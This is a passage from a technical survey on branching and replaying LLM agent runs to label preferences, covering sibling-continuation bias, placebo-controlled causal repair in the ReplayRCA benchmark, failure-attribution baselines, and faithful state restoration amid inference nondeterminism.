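They differ only in the weight, which is 1 − p for step-level DPO and p(1 − p) for the comparison within a tree.

| Agent's chance of winning from the fork | Weight in step-level DPO | Weight within a tree |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The factor p(1 − p) is half the probability that two random continuations have different results, so the agent learns most from a tree when it wins about half the time. DPO must be given a winning and a losing continuation, and it then pushes the agent hardest towards wins it rarely achieves. This helps if the rare win came from a good decision the agent usually misses, but does harm if the win was a fluke, such as a search query that happened to suit the search engine.

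### Comparing the original run with a fresh sibling

Comparing the original run with a new continuation may be unfair, even though they share a prefix. If a program forks a run at some point because the agent did something unusual there, the original continuation was selected for being unusual, while the new one shows what the agent normally does.

Fu and colleagues measured this effect in 1,536 pairs, where the original continuation scored 7.8 percentage points lower than the fresh one on average. In a related test on the scale used for training, the gap between original and fresh continuations was 0.076. The gap between two fresh continuations from the same fork was 0.001, too small to distinguish from zero.

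The bias is worse if a developer picks forks in runs that failed. Because the original run failed, it can only tie with a fresh sibling or lose to it. If the agent succeeds 30% of the time from that state, the fresh sibling wins 30% of the comparisons and ties the rest, even when both runs made the same decision at the fork. To learn which decision was better, the developer should compare fresh siblings with each other, not with the original.

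SIPO (selective-inference policy optimisation) draws two fresh continuations from each chosen fork and halves the number of forks, so the total stays at 22 runs per question. It keeps the original run but corrects its score according to how highly its unusual text ranked among the candidates. It also rescales the measure of unusualness to keep the balance between revisiting a fork and trying a new one stable as the model changes.

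With all three changes, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on multi-search questions rose from 43.0% to 46.6%. Drawing two fresh siblings and correcting the original's score each raised it by only 0.4 points alone. Each variant was trained only once, so gains that small could be chance, and the evidence that correcting the bias helps is much weaker than the evidence that the bias exists.

### Branching in robot training

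To turn on a tap, a simulated robot has to reach the sink and then grip and turn the handle. If two independent attempts end differently, the cause may be the position from which each began to grip. *Z-1 (2026)*, which trains a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements, holds the opening fixed within a group of runs. One run performs the approach, the program copies the simulator's state, and the other runs start from that copy.

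Training then ignores the shared movements, because identical actions would otherwise earn credit in one branch and blame in another, so the robot learns nothing about how to approach the sink. A second variant therefore splits the group in stages. With four runs, all four share the first half of the approach, each pair shares its own second half, and then all four separate. Training leaves out only the part that all four share.

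On the tap task, both variants reached a higher success rate than ordinary GRPO. The staged version ended highest, but it sometimes made training unstable. This evidence comes from a single task. In the simpler version, the shared opening also shrank by one segment per training step until it was gone, so for part of training the runs were independent. Across 24 kitchen tasks, success rose from 67.4% to 80.6%, but the method used there also changed the reward and which parts of the model were trained.

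### Whether judges agree more about siblings

All these training results rely on automatic rewards, such as a matching answer or a passed test. They show that branching can help when a program measures each result, but not that a person or a model judge labels siblings more accurately than independent runs.

No published study appears to have measured whether annotators agree more about sibling runs. Agreement could be higher because siblings give annotators less to read and begin from the same state. Knox and colleagues found in their delivery van study that people only partly correct for differences in the starting state. But siblings are also closer in quality, which could lower agreement because mistakes are more common on close pairs.

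The variance example shows how large this second effect could be. If the result is a quality score instead of a pass or fail, with the same variances, the typical difference is √0.50 = 0.71 between two independent runs and √0.20 = 0.45 between two siblings. If these differences and the judge's errors both follow a bell curve, and the judge typically misjudges a difference by 0.3, it picks the better run 87% of the time for independent runs and 81% for siblings. The shared prefix would have to reduce the judge's typical error by 37% to make it as accurate on siblings as on independent runs. An automatic reward avoids this problem because the program doesn't become less accurate when two results are close.

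The nearest evidence about people comes from judgements of single actions. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind (2025)*, annotators read a conversation and decided whether the agent should next answer directly or call a tool for newer information. Their agreement was 0.86 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. But the study dropped 46% of its 5,592 cases because the annotators' average answer was not clearly on one side. If those cases had been used for training, many of the labels would have been close to guesses.

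In *When Actions Go Off-Task (2026)*, three annotators labelled individual actions by computer-use agents as serving the user's task or departing from it in one of three ways. Their kappa was 0.84, after another annotator had removed uninformative steps such as waiting. These figures suggest that people can agree well about one step in a known context, but neither study had people compare two continuations.

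Robot studies are closer in form, but they don't settle the question either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues often paired clips with the same starting state, but they were comparing ways to instruct people, not ways to pair clips. *STAIR (2025)* deals with clips from different stages of a task, but the researchers provided the human labels themselves, with only 20 per task in one of the tests.

To test whether a shared prefix makes runs easier to judge, a developer could make one pair of siblings and one pair of independent runs for each of 100 tasks, and have the same two annotators judge both pairs. The developer should report the annotators' agreement separately for pairs with a large and a small difference in measured quality. Otherwise, agreement on siblings could be low because they were close in quality, even if the shared prefix made them easier to judge.

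### What siblings can miss

A saved prefix may come from an older version of the agent. After some training, the shop's agent might test its migration script on a copy of the database and never again leave the real one half-migrated. Labels on restoring versus patching would still be correct for the old fork state, but the agent would rarely need them. Prefixes written by a stronger model or a person have the same problem if the agent can't reach the fork state by itself. The developer should therefore periodically collect new prefixes from the current agent.

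Near-duplicate siblings also waste effort. If the agent almost always restores the backup, four continuations may contain four restorations and no patch. Different actions often lead to the same result too. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time from the fork, 82% of sibling pairs will have the same result. Choosing forks well can help. On software tasks, He and colleagues found a useful difference between runs in 94% of training steps with their method, compared with 71% with GRPO. A developer can also force the agent to try a different action, but then some labels will be for actions it would hardly ever choose.

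The most serious gap is that comparing branches can miss an early mistake they all inherit. Suppose the agent's backup in the first ten steps had left out the column of order notes. Every sibling that restored that backup would lose the notes, just as dropping the column does. A judge comparing two of these siblings could label them accurately without learning that the backup was bad. To find the mistake, the judge would need a run that made a different backup.

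Complete runs from the start are therefore still necessary. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, one initial run with five branches led to a score of 33.6%, while two initial runs with two branches each led to 36.8% with a similar budget. For the shop, the developer could split the budget between several fresh migrations and a few forks of each, and use the column search on the fresh migrations to check whether the trouble began before step ten.

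## Estimating a reached state by continuing from it

Judges find it hardest to decide how good two very different situations are, such as the databases that runs A and B left behind. A developer who can restore both databases can have an agent continue from each one several times and count how often the work ends well, instead of asking a judge to imagine what would happen next. Each continuation is called a *counterfactual rollout*.

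### Averaging several continuations

Suppose π continues k times from state s, and each outcome Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The estimate of the state's value is the average outcome:

V̂(s, π) = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Yₖ) / k

The estimate has no systematic error if the continuations are independent and the checker that decides what counts as a success is right. *Hista and Numca* (2026) uses this average as the reference value for testing quicker ways to estimate states. But with few continuations the average can be far off. If the true success rates from two states are p and q, the standard error of the estimated difference is

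√(p(1 − p)/k + q(1 − q)/k)

Suppose the agent would turn run A's database into a finished, intact one 80% of the time, and run B's 30% of the time. With five continuations from each, the standard error of the difference in success rates is √(0.16/5 + 0.21/5) = 0.27, so the true gap of 0.5 is a little under two standard errors. Run A's database will have more successful continuations than run B's 92% of the time, the same number 6% of the time, and fewer 2% of the time.

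Pairs of states with similar rates need far more continuations. If the rates were 55% and 45%, five continuations from each state would put the better one ahead only half the time and the worse one ahead 26% of the time. The table shows how many continuations of each state are needed for the true gap to equal two standard errors.

| Success rates | Continuations of each state |
|---|---|
| 80% and 30% | 6 |
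| 65% and 35% | about 20 |
| 60% and 40% | about 50 |
| 55% and 45% | about 200 |

Mistakes do the least harm for the pairs of states that take the most continuations to tell apart. A developer could start with five continuations of each state and add more only if the result is close and the choice matters. They should fix the number of extra continuations in advance, because stopping as soon as one state is ahead exaggerates the gap.

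Continuing a run can be slow even with a small model. *ProAct* (2026), which trains agents to look ahead, reports that a model with 4 billion parameters took 3 to 6 seconds for a single step. *TSR* (2026) scores the opening parts of runs by continuing them to the end, and notes that this takes additional compute.

### Subtracting a placebo

A developer may also want to know whether a correction would have made a failed run succeed. Suppose they restore run B to the moment before it dropped the column, make the agent inspect the column instead, and see four of five continuations succeed. The developer can't attribute all four successes to the correction, because the agent might have noticed the problem without it on a second try.

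In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 536 failed runs by teams of agents on web tasks and reran the tasks from the start without guidance. A rerun reproduced the original failure only 68% of the time, even with the sampling temperature at zero. Up to three reruns solved the task in 6.9% of cases. Their method, which replays the run up to a suspicious step and corrects the run there, solved 20.2% with one attempt.

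A *placebo* continuation controls for such luck at the step in question. The developer restores the same state, repeats the agent's original action and lets the agent continue. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, made this the basis of a benchmark published in October 2026. They define *causal repair* as

average outcome after the replacement action − average outcome after the original action

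with five continuations for each. In the notation used for forks, this estimates Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a), where a′ is the replacement and a the original action. If the shop's agent succeeds four times out of five after inspecting the column, and once out of five after dropping it again, the repair is worth 60 points.

The placebo also removes any effect of the restart itself. Without a placebo, a method can look better just because its test cases are easy to rescue. Canale and Soulis found no earlier replay method that reports a paired placebo. They count *CausalFlow* (2026), which changes single steps in failed runs and re-executes what follows, among those without one.

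### Thirteen models, 62 failures

The tasks in ReplayRCA are set in the simulated back office of an online retailer. An agent has to pay compensation for late deliveries, handle product recalls or correct stock records, with up to 15 tools in most tasks. The tasks contain traps such as an outdated policy document or a second customer with the same name. A program compares the final records with the correct ones, and refunds must match to the cent.

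Canale and Soulis wanted failures that were not just bad luck. They kept a failed run as a candidate only if the agent failed at least two of three attempts at the task, which left 78 failures. They added 65 successful runs and calibrated all 143 by repeating the agent's own first irreversible action five times and letting it continue each time. A failure stayed in the pool if at most one continuation succeeded, and a success stayed if at least four did. This left 103 runs, including 62 failures. The agents succeeded in 3.5% of the calibration continuations from those failures.

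Five continuations filter runs only roughly. An agent that would rescue a run 40% of the time still has a one in three chance of succeeding at most once in five tries. The calibration also covers only one step of each run. When the researchers restarted the same 62 failures from random steps and repeated the original action, 27.7% of continuations succeeded. Many of those steps probably came before the agent's mistake. Each correction therefore needs a placebo at its own step, even after calibration.

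For the post-hoc test, 13 models read the full record of each failed run, which averaged 66 steps. They knew that the run had failed but not why. Each model chose one step and a replacement action for it, and the original agent continued from there. A program removed or shortened free text in the replacement action so that the model could not use it to pass a plan to the agent.

Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair, at +51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the researchers split the failures into random halves and ranked the models on each, the two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.47. They estimate that reliably detecting a 10-point gap would take about 84 failures.

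The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning effort, and at that setting Claude Haiku 5.5 reached +47.4. So the benchmark shows that current models can repair about half of such failures with one action, but it doesn't show which model is best at it. There were five failures that no model repaired in any continuation.

More continuations would hardly have changed the ranking. Using one continuation per correction instead of five changed a model's score by only 3.2 points on average, because errors on individual failures mostly cancel out across all 62. They can't cancel out this way in a label for one pair. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all the failures a second time, its overall score changed by 3.5 points, but its score on a single failure changed by 21 points on average. A developer who wants to rank judges should therefore add failures, and one who wants to label a particular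 pair should add continuations.

### One failure with several repairs

In one of the failed runs, the agent paid the right compensation but sent the customer an incomplete email at step 43. Seven models replaced the email, and all five continuations then succeeded, compared with one of five after the placebo. Two models instead made the agent look up an order at step 34, before it wrote anything. Three of five continuations then succeeded, compared with none after the placebo.

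Another model changed a correct refund at step 42, so every continuation failed. After the placebo at that step, three of five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five after the placebo at step 43. This is probably because the agent could rewrite the email after the step 42 placebo, whereas the step 43 placebo sent the same incomplete email again. With only five continuations each, the difference could also be chance.

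A human annotator asked to label the decisive mistake would have to choose between step 34 and step 43, and a benchmark built on that label would mark the other answer wrong. Canale and Soulis accept both, because a correction at either step saves the run. However, their score doesn't show where a failure began. If an agent skips a policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40, a correction at either step may work. Someone who wants to know why agents skip policies still needs a label for step 5.

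### Always naming the last step

A model can also match labels of the decisive mistake without reading the run. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested the rule "always name the last step" on failed customer-service runs. On three sets of runs, the rule matched the label 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, more often than any other method they tried.

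The reason is how they made the labels. A program searched for the first action after which even the correct remaining actions could no longer reach the goal. Most failures had no such action (in the larger collection, only 66 of 596 did), because the agent gave up while the task was still possible. For these, the label marked the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the last step. On 38 failures with a confirmed point of no return, the best rule based on position alone was right 44.2% of the time, and a random guess was right 42.5% of the time.

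The 67 to 96% applies only to those three sets, whose labels came from a program, though Canale and Soulis cite it as a result about existing benchmarks in general. The shortcut is much weaker on human labels. In Who&When, a collection of failed runs by teams of agents, the best of three rules (always picking the first, middle or last step) scored 12% on one part and 16% on the other. On the two parts of TRAIL, the best scores were 10% and 3%.

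A step's position alone can still help a judge guess the label. A rule that always names the second step scored 26% on one part of Who&When, slightly more than the best method in the benchmark's original paper. The best later method reached 52%, so reading the run does help. A developer who tests judges against human labels should report how such rules score on the same runs, because 26% accuracy means little if a fixed guess does as well.

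The definition of "decisive" can matter as much as how carefully a judge reads. When Naagarajan and Streif told one model judge that giving up counts as the decisive step, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set of runs. Human annotators probably need an equally clear definition. Luan and colleagues trained three annotators on shared examples and asked for the earliest step that the record showed to be at fault and that someone could act on. All three chose the same step in 73.9% of runs. Pairs of students in *LongRCA Bench* agreed far less often, at 40.3%, though the runs also differed.

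In the benchmark that accompanies Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, annotators marked the first step from which a failed run could no longer recover. Such a label is a prediction that the agent will fail if it continues from there, so a developer can test it by continuing the run several times from just before and just after the step. If the agent often succeeds from just after it, the annotator was wrong.

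The same test helps evaluate the last-step rule. When Canale and Soulis made GPT-6.1 Sol intervene at the last step of every run but let it choose the action, its causal repair fell from 45.2 to 28.1. But when models chose the last step themselves, 90% of continuations succeeded, typically because the run lacked only one final action.

Agreeing with other models didn't guarantee that a model's choices were useful, either. GPT-6 Astra agreed most often with the majority of other models on which step to pick, but came eighth for causal repair.

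### Testing corrections before training on them

Developers can also use continuations to decide which corrections an agent should learn from. *MAGMA-GEN* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) did this for simulated robots that make coffee, do laundry and sort objects. A robot can choose the right action and still fail because an object slips from its grip, so a failed run doesn't show that the decision was bad.

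In this system, a second model, the coach, has access to the true rules of the task, which the robot has to infer from instructions. The coach reads a failed stretch, guesses which decision was wrong, and proposes a replacement or a recovery action. The program restores the simulator, carries out the proposal, and lets the current robot model continue. An action's score is the share of continuations that complete that stage of the task. For each state, the program keeps the highest-scoring action, whether it came from the coach or the robot, as long as at least one continuation succeeded.

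Only 54.5% of the coach's 3,114 proposals passed this test, even though the coach had information that the robot lacked. A robot trained on untested proposals recovered from 5.0% of deliberately introduced faults, compared with 26.3% for one trained with testing. Filtering out bad proposals may not account for all of that gain, because continuing from a proposal also takes the robot to new states, which supplied about two fifths of the training examples.

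The rule for keeping actions is lenient. An action that works only 10% of the time has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five continuations, and may then be the best one recorded for that state. A developer with a larger budget could pick the best action from one set of continuations and remeasure it with a second set.

Bernat and colleagues also made their comparisons fairer by using the same random events in every sibling branch. At the beginning of a stage, their program sets which grips will slip and which objects the robot will fail to see, and every branch uses those settings. Suppose the same were possible for the shop, and run A's database could be rescued under all the conditions in which run B's could. With success rates of 80% and 30% and five continuations from each run, the standard error of the difference would fall from 0.27 to 0.22. But a developer should repeat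 the comparison under several draws, because an action may do better only under one particular set of slips. In software, much of the randomness comes from the model's own sampling, which is harder to match once two branches contain different text.

### Predicting the value instead

When continuing would take too much time or compute, or nobody can restore the state, a trained model can estimate the chance of success instead. *Choosing Before Acting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict how likely a task is to succeed if the agent makes a particular tool call next. The paper calls this comparative value estimation, because the model learns from pairs of calls in the same or a similar situation.

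In an initial test, the tool that the agent preferred had a lower success rate than an alternative at 49% of the forks examined, so an agent's own preference isn't enough. Of the failed runs, 95% were still unrecoverable after going back one step, and 76% after going back four. This is another reason for anyone choosing fork points by hand to include one well before the visible failure.

A log shows only the call the agent made, so the researchers had to get the other half of each pair from elsewhere. They matched logged runs that reached similar situations and then used different tools. They built a simulator that assigns each tool and each transition between tools a probability of working, and multiplies these probabilities along a path without running any real tools. They also had a language model predict how the task would continue after each of two calls and judge whether it would succeed.

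The predictions were good for short tasks and poor for long ones. The correlation between predicted and observed gaps in value was 0.90 on tasks with about three tool calls and 0.31 on tasks with about 13. Without training on the gap itself, the correlation on the longer tasks was −0.13. Agents that used the predictions completed about 10 percentage points more tasks on average than the best competing method, though GPT-4o judged completion from the record of tool calls and results.

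A predictor with a correlation of 0.31 can't replace continuations for a 20-step migration. It could still help choose which pairs of states to run continuations from, since a wrong guess there only wastes some compute.

*Beyond Skill Evolution*, by Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), uses a test that falls between predicting and continuing, and takes less compute than continuing. It keeps the run up to some step, changes the information the agent sees, and samples only the next decision several times. This shows whether the change affects what the agent does next, but not whether it leads to a better state.

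### Choosing who continues

The value of a state depends on who takes over, so a developer has to decide this before measuring anything. With invented numbers, the shop's two databases might compare like this:

| Who continues | Run A's database | Run B's database |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that made both runs | 80% succeed | 30% succeed |
| A stronger agent | 98% succeed | 90% succeed |
| An engineer who knows about the notes | A morning's work | Half an hour's work |

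A stronger agent can recover from almost any state, so the gap shrinks from 50 points to 8, and telling the two databases apart takes about 70 continuations of each instead of six. The order reverses if the engineer continues the work, because finishing run A's migration takes all morning, while copying one column from the backup into the other database is quick for someone who knows it is missing.

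For training, the same agent should usually continue from the reached state, because its own later mistakes will affect the outcome. Canale and Soulis did this, as did Bernat and colleagues. The resulting values apply only to that agent, so the developer should measure again once it improves.

Using a stronger agent can also remove the failures a study needs. Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash. Its 210 first attempts produced only three repeatable failures, and it rescued those in 60%, 80% and 80% of the calibration continuations, so none was usable.

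If the shop wants to know which database to keep, the person who will repair it should do the continuation. Repeating this is hard because an engineer who has repaired a database once will be faster the second time. The shop would need a different engineer for each continuation, so it could probably run only one or two continuations per database.

The two extremes take less compute but measure something else. Naagarajan and Streif in effect use a perfect successor, because their program applies the known correct actions to the state. This shows whether anyone could still have saved the run, but it is little evidence of whether the agent would have saved it. *ProAct* replaces the language model with a program that acts at random. In some environments, random moves succeed more often from a good position than from a bad one, but random commands would almost never finish a migration from either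 database, so their success rates couldn't be used to compare the two.

The estimate also depends on what the successor knows. Run B's agent had decided that the column was a leftover, and it will probably still believe this if it continues with its own log. A newcomer who sees only the database and the instructions might check whether the column is needed. To compare only the databases, the developer should give a newcomer the same briefing for both, but to compare the complete situations, including any misleading notes, the developer should start each continuation with that run's log.

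### When the checker can't see the loss

All of these estimates count successes, so they are only as good as the program or person that decides what a success is. More continuations reduce the noise but don't correct errors in that judgment. For example, the shop's tests ignore the order notes, so every continuation of run B's database succeeds immediately, while continuations of run A's database succeed 80% of the time. With 200 continuations of each, run B's database would score higher by seven standard errors, even though its order notes are gone.

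The back office in ReplayRCA avoids most of this problem because its developers generated the tasks and so know the correct final records. But the program checks only the net change in stock, so an agent that books a loss by mistake and then reverses it passes, even though a colleague who looked at the stock in between would have seen the wrong number.

A real shop has no such answer key, but it could add the column search to its tests. A continuation from run B's database would then succeed only if the agent found the loss and restored the notes from the backup, which is the kind of success the 30% above refers to. The owner would also have to list the columns that the migration should drop, or the tests would fail runs that correctly dropped them.

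A small change to the check can greatly change the result. On failed coding runs, Naagarajan and Streif inserted the known correct repair after each step and tested whether the code then passed. By this test, 7.6% of the failures had gone past a point of no return. When they checked only whether the repair could still be applied to the files, the figure was 52.4%.

Continuations miss some losses because they appear only outside what a developer can restore and rerun. For example, a customer may call long after the continuations have ended about an arrangement that was recorded only in the order notes. Continuations also can't be used to determine how many unconverted tables the notes are worth, so the developer should report separately the share of continuations that finish the tables, the share that keep the notes, and the time each takes. Someone should also read a few of the continuations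 that passed to look for damage that no test covers.

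## Restoring a saved state faithfully

A continuation from run B's database is evidence about run B only if the restored state matches the state run B reached. Comparing sibling runs also requires faithful restoring, because the value of the fork state cancels out only if both runs start from the same state. Copying the database files is not enough, since what happens next also depends on things outside them.

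### What a state includes

| Part of the state | In the shop | If the developer doesn't restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Files and databases | The half-converted tables and the backup | The agent works on different data |
| Running processes | The database server and what it holds in memory | Memory and disk contradict each other |
| Position in the random-number sequence | Which simulated faults come next | The continuation has different luck |
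| Login tokens | The agent's access to the shop's systems | The shop rejects the agent's next command |
| Clock | The date on which a clean-up job deletes old backups | The backup with the order notes may be gone |
| Outside services | Emails that the agent has already sent | Customers get a second email |
| The history the agent sees | Its log of the first ten steps | The agent repeats work or lacks a fact it had read |

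A developer has to restore files and processes together. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that restoring only the files leaves a running program with contents in memory that no longer exist on disk, while restoring only the program leaves it working on files that have changed since the save.

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) describe a restore that failed without an error in AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates everyday apps such as a phone, email and a music service. They copied saved database files back into place, but the software kept using the old databases it held in memory. They discovered this only by comparing the restored data with the saved data.

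Copying a running process can also duplicate things that should be unique. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) lists secret keys, request ID generators, and network connections meant for a single client. Two continuations of the migration could therefore give different orders the same ID.

### Exact replay and equal odds

In an exact replay, the same actions and random events lead to identical results. Two states can also be equal only *in distribution*, meaning that every outcome is as likely from one as from the other, although individual continuations differ.

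To estimate a success rate, the restored run only needs to match the original in distribution, because the developer averages over chance anyway. But only an exact replay can support a claim about one particular run, such as that run B would have kept the notes if the agent had inspected the column and all later random events had been the same.

The most important requirement for a preference between sibling runs is that both start from the same restored copy. The comparison is then fair even if the copy differs from the state in the original run. But the label applies to the copy, so the developer has to compare the copy with the original run to know whether the agent ever reached such a state.

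Restoring the random generator's state exactly can make repeated runs misleading. According to *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021), copies of one virtual machine may all start with the same random-generator state. Five continuations would then face the same simulated faults, so all five could succeed because of the same lucky draw. To estimate a success rate, the developer should give each continuation its own random seed. To compare two actions under the same conditions, as Bernat and colleagues did with their robots, the developer should run each action once with each seed.

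### Identical snapshots with different futures

Developers often check a restored state with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether states with identical hashes also continue identically. They used a benchmark whose tools can fail at random, and replaced the language model with a fixed program that retries failed calls. At each of 24 states, they let the original process continue and restored the snapshot into five new processes, all started from the original run's seed.

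The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the live run in 9 states when 5% of tool calls failed and in 20 states when 20% failed. They differed because the snapshot did not record the position in the random-number sequence. Every copy started the sequence from the beginning, while the live run had already used some of its numbers in earlier steps.

Saving and restoring the random number generator's position removed every difference between the restored copies and the original run. Rebuilding the state by repeating the recorded steps also worked, because this uses up the same random numbers. Before either fix, the copies matched each other perfectly, so a developer who compared only the copies would have missed the error.

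The final grade didn't show it either, because the program kept retrying until it succeeded and so got the same grade in every state. A real agent might change its plan after a failed call, but the experiment didn't measure that.

How much the error matters depends on the claim being made. The copies differed from the live run about as often as they would have with fresh random numbers (the expected shares were 45% and 84%). They were therefore not exact replays, but these differences are not evidence that the odds were wrong. For estimating a success rate, the bigger problem is that the copies agreed with each other. With the same tool failures and no model involved, five continuations contain no more information than one.

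### Strict and loose checks

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) asked how many old runs a developer could reproduce. They took all 71 failed runs from a collection of AppWorld runs by a GPT-4o agent and executed the recorded code again, twice under each of two settings. One setting used the declared random seed, and the other also reset the random generator to that seed before every interaction. The table shows how many of the 71 replays matched the original under three checks.

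| What has to match | Declared settings | Resetting before every interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

The strictest check makes the declared settings look much worse than they were. Of the 29 replays it rejected, 25 had stopped at a message whose text differed only in a login token's expiry time. When Liu and Lu ran the rest of the code for those replays, 24 reached the same databases and verdict, and one ran out of time.

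Strict checks also change which runs are left to study. Under the declared settings, all 41 runs with at most one login passed, but only 1 of the 30 with more logins did. Only 4 of the 24 longest runs passed. A labelling project that used this rule would have kept mostly short, simple runs and lost the pairs that are hardest to judge. Ignoring the text is also unsafe, because a live agent might read the expiry time and act on it.

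Checking only the printed output and the verdict can miss real differences. In four replays, both matched, but rows in the phone's database, including users and messages, did not. The verdict covers only what the benchmark's tests check.

Even the strictest check missed one important difference. One run had logged in 20 times. The original log and the replay with resetting had only one token, while the replay with declared settings used 20 different ones. Both replays passed because the code had printed only the first token.

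Liu and Lu then added a logout and, after it, an attempt to change a playlist using the first token. With one shared token, the logout had cancelled it, so the service rejected the change. With separate tokens, the first still worked, so the change went through.

A check is therefore good enough only for some of the ways the run could continue. For the shop, the developer should compare every table row by row, including the order notes, and confirm that the agent's login still works. A change in the wording of a log line matters less, unless the agent will read that line.

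### Live websites, accounts and outside services

*Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied recovery from errors on isolated test computers because developers usually can't reset a live website. The researchers replayed the recorded actions of each successful run several times and kept only the runs that succeeded every time. This gives a reliable reference but limits the results to tasks where the environment behaves predictably.

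They count two states as the same if the same later actions lead to the same results, because identical screenshots can hide differences such as a changed settings file. They also compare what is visible on the screen. People are not a good substitute for these tests. When 12 annotators judged whether a restored state matched its target, they agreed 82% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.45.

When no snapshot exists, a developer might ask the agent to undo its own steps, but agents do this too unreliably to produce the starting point for a labelled pair. In the study, the best open model restored the earlier state in fewer than 1% of cases when it wasn't explicitly told to. An explicit instruction raised the success rate by about 18 percentage points on average across the agents, but even the best agents often failed.

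*Safe to Resume?* (2026) notes that a restore cannot bring back the state of outside services, even if it covers a machine's files, memory and running programs. If the shop's database runs on a separate server, a snapshot of the agent's machine leaves out the database the developer wants to compare.

*ACRFence* (2026) proposes recording every irreversible call to an outside service. If the agent repeats a call after a restore, the system returns the recorded response without contacting the service. If the new call differs in substance, for example by paying a different recipient, the system blocks it until someone explicitly opens a new branch. This protects customers, but a sibling that takes a different route will soon make calls that have no recorded response. A simulated service that each sibling can change independently is better for comparing them.

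Even on separate machines, each sibling needs its own test account, so that one agent's logout or changed setting can't disrupt the other's work.

### Models that don't repeat themselves

Even if everything is restored exactly, a hosted model may give a different next response. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines reports asking an open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

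The cause is that computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change a sum. For instance, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

Thinking Machines wrote routines that always add numbers in the same order, and all 1,000 answers were identical. On a separate speed test, an improved version of the routines took 42 seconds instead of 26. The routines help only developers who run the model themselves. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent repeated requests with the same seed to a hosted model, none of the four answers matched the original, while all 34 matched on a server they controlled.

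A temperature setting can lead people to expect too much or too little variation between runs. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's documentation, which states that its reasoning model accepts a temperature setting but ignores it. Mehta found that Gemini 3 Pro, at a temperature of 0.7, produced identical action sequences in over 99% of runs until another sampling setting was lowered. Five continuations from that endpoint would have looked like strong evidence even though they were nearly identical.

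Setting the temperature to zero can also change the agent that the developer wants to measure. One coding agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 31.4% of tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero. On Mehta's short search tasks, however, accuracy hardly changed, and two of the four models took the same actions every time at temperature zero.

For hosted models, a developer should plan for equality in distribution, keep the agent's normal settings and run several continuations. Providers may also update a model without notice. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) ran the methods it compared on the same day and fixed the model version where the provider allowed it. The shop's developer could take a similar precaution by alternating between continuations of run A and run B.

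### The time and memory that snapshots take

Dong and colleagues measured how long several systems took to save and restore an agent's working environment during software repair tasks.

| System | Saving | Restoring |
|---|---|---|
| Copying files and repeating earlier actions | 0.31 s, once per run | 14.2 s |
| CubeSandbox (whole virtual machine) | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
| E2B (whole virtual machine) | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
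| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

DeltaBox is faster because it saves only what changed. An average step altered about 0.005% of the file data and 12% of the memory. The speed matters when a search program constantly jumps between states. In such a search, saving and restoring took up 42% of the running time with E2B and 46% with CubeSandbox.

A labelling project restores states far less often. Restoring the state for 25 continuations would take about 11 seconds in total with E2B, or six minutes by repeating the actions, while an annotator may need 20 minutes to read a single run. The project should therefore choose a system by what it saves rather than by its speed. DeltaBox, for example, doesn't save files outside the task's own folder.

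Memory can become the tighter limit. Keeping a copy ready for every step increased DeltaBox's memory use 4.7 times within 28 saved states. Many steps only read files, so the developer can skip saving after them and repeat those reads when restoring.

### Checks for a labelling project

Before collecting labels, a developer can test the restoring procedure on a sample of runs:

1. Write down which parts of the state the snapshot contains and which it leaves out.
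2. Save the state between two steps and before any grading program runs. In 10 of Liu and Lu's replays, grading first made a later export read from the wrong database.
3. Compare hashes after restoring. Then change one row on purpose and confirm that the hash changes. This tests only the data that the snapshot includes.
4. Repeat the original run's next actions from the restored state, and compare the output, the database rows and the verdict with the original, each separately. Canale and Soulis require every observation to match byte for byte before they test a correction, which their fully predictable simulation makes possible.
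5. Run an unedited control. Restore the state, leave the history and the next decision alone, and let the agent continue normally.

The control shows whether restoring a state changes the agent's chance of success. Suppose the developer saves 100 migrations at step ten. If 60% of the original runs succeed but only 40% of the control continuations do, something important is probably missing from the snapshot. With 100 states, the difference has a standard error of up to about 7 percentage points, so this test can't rule out a small effect.

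The developer must choose the states before knowing how the runs end, because continuations of failed runs will look better than the originals even if restoring works perfectly. It also helps to decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable, and to record which runs fail the checks. If most of the runs that fail the checks are long and include several logins, repairing the restore procedure is better than dropping them.

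## What training on whole-run preferences teaches a model

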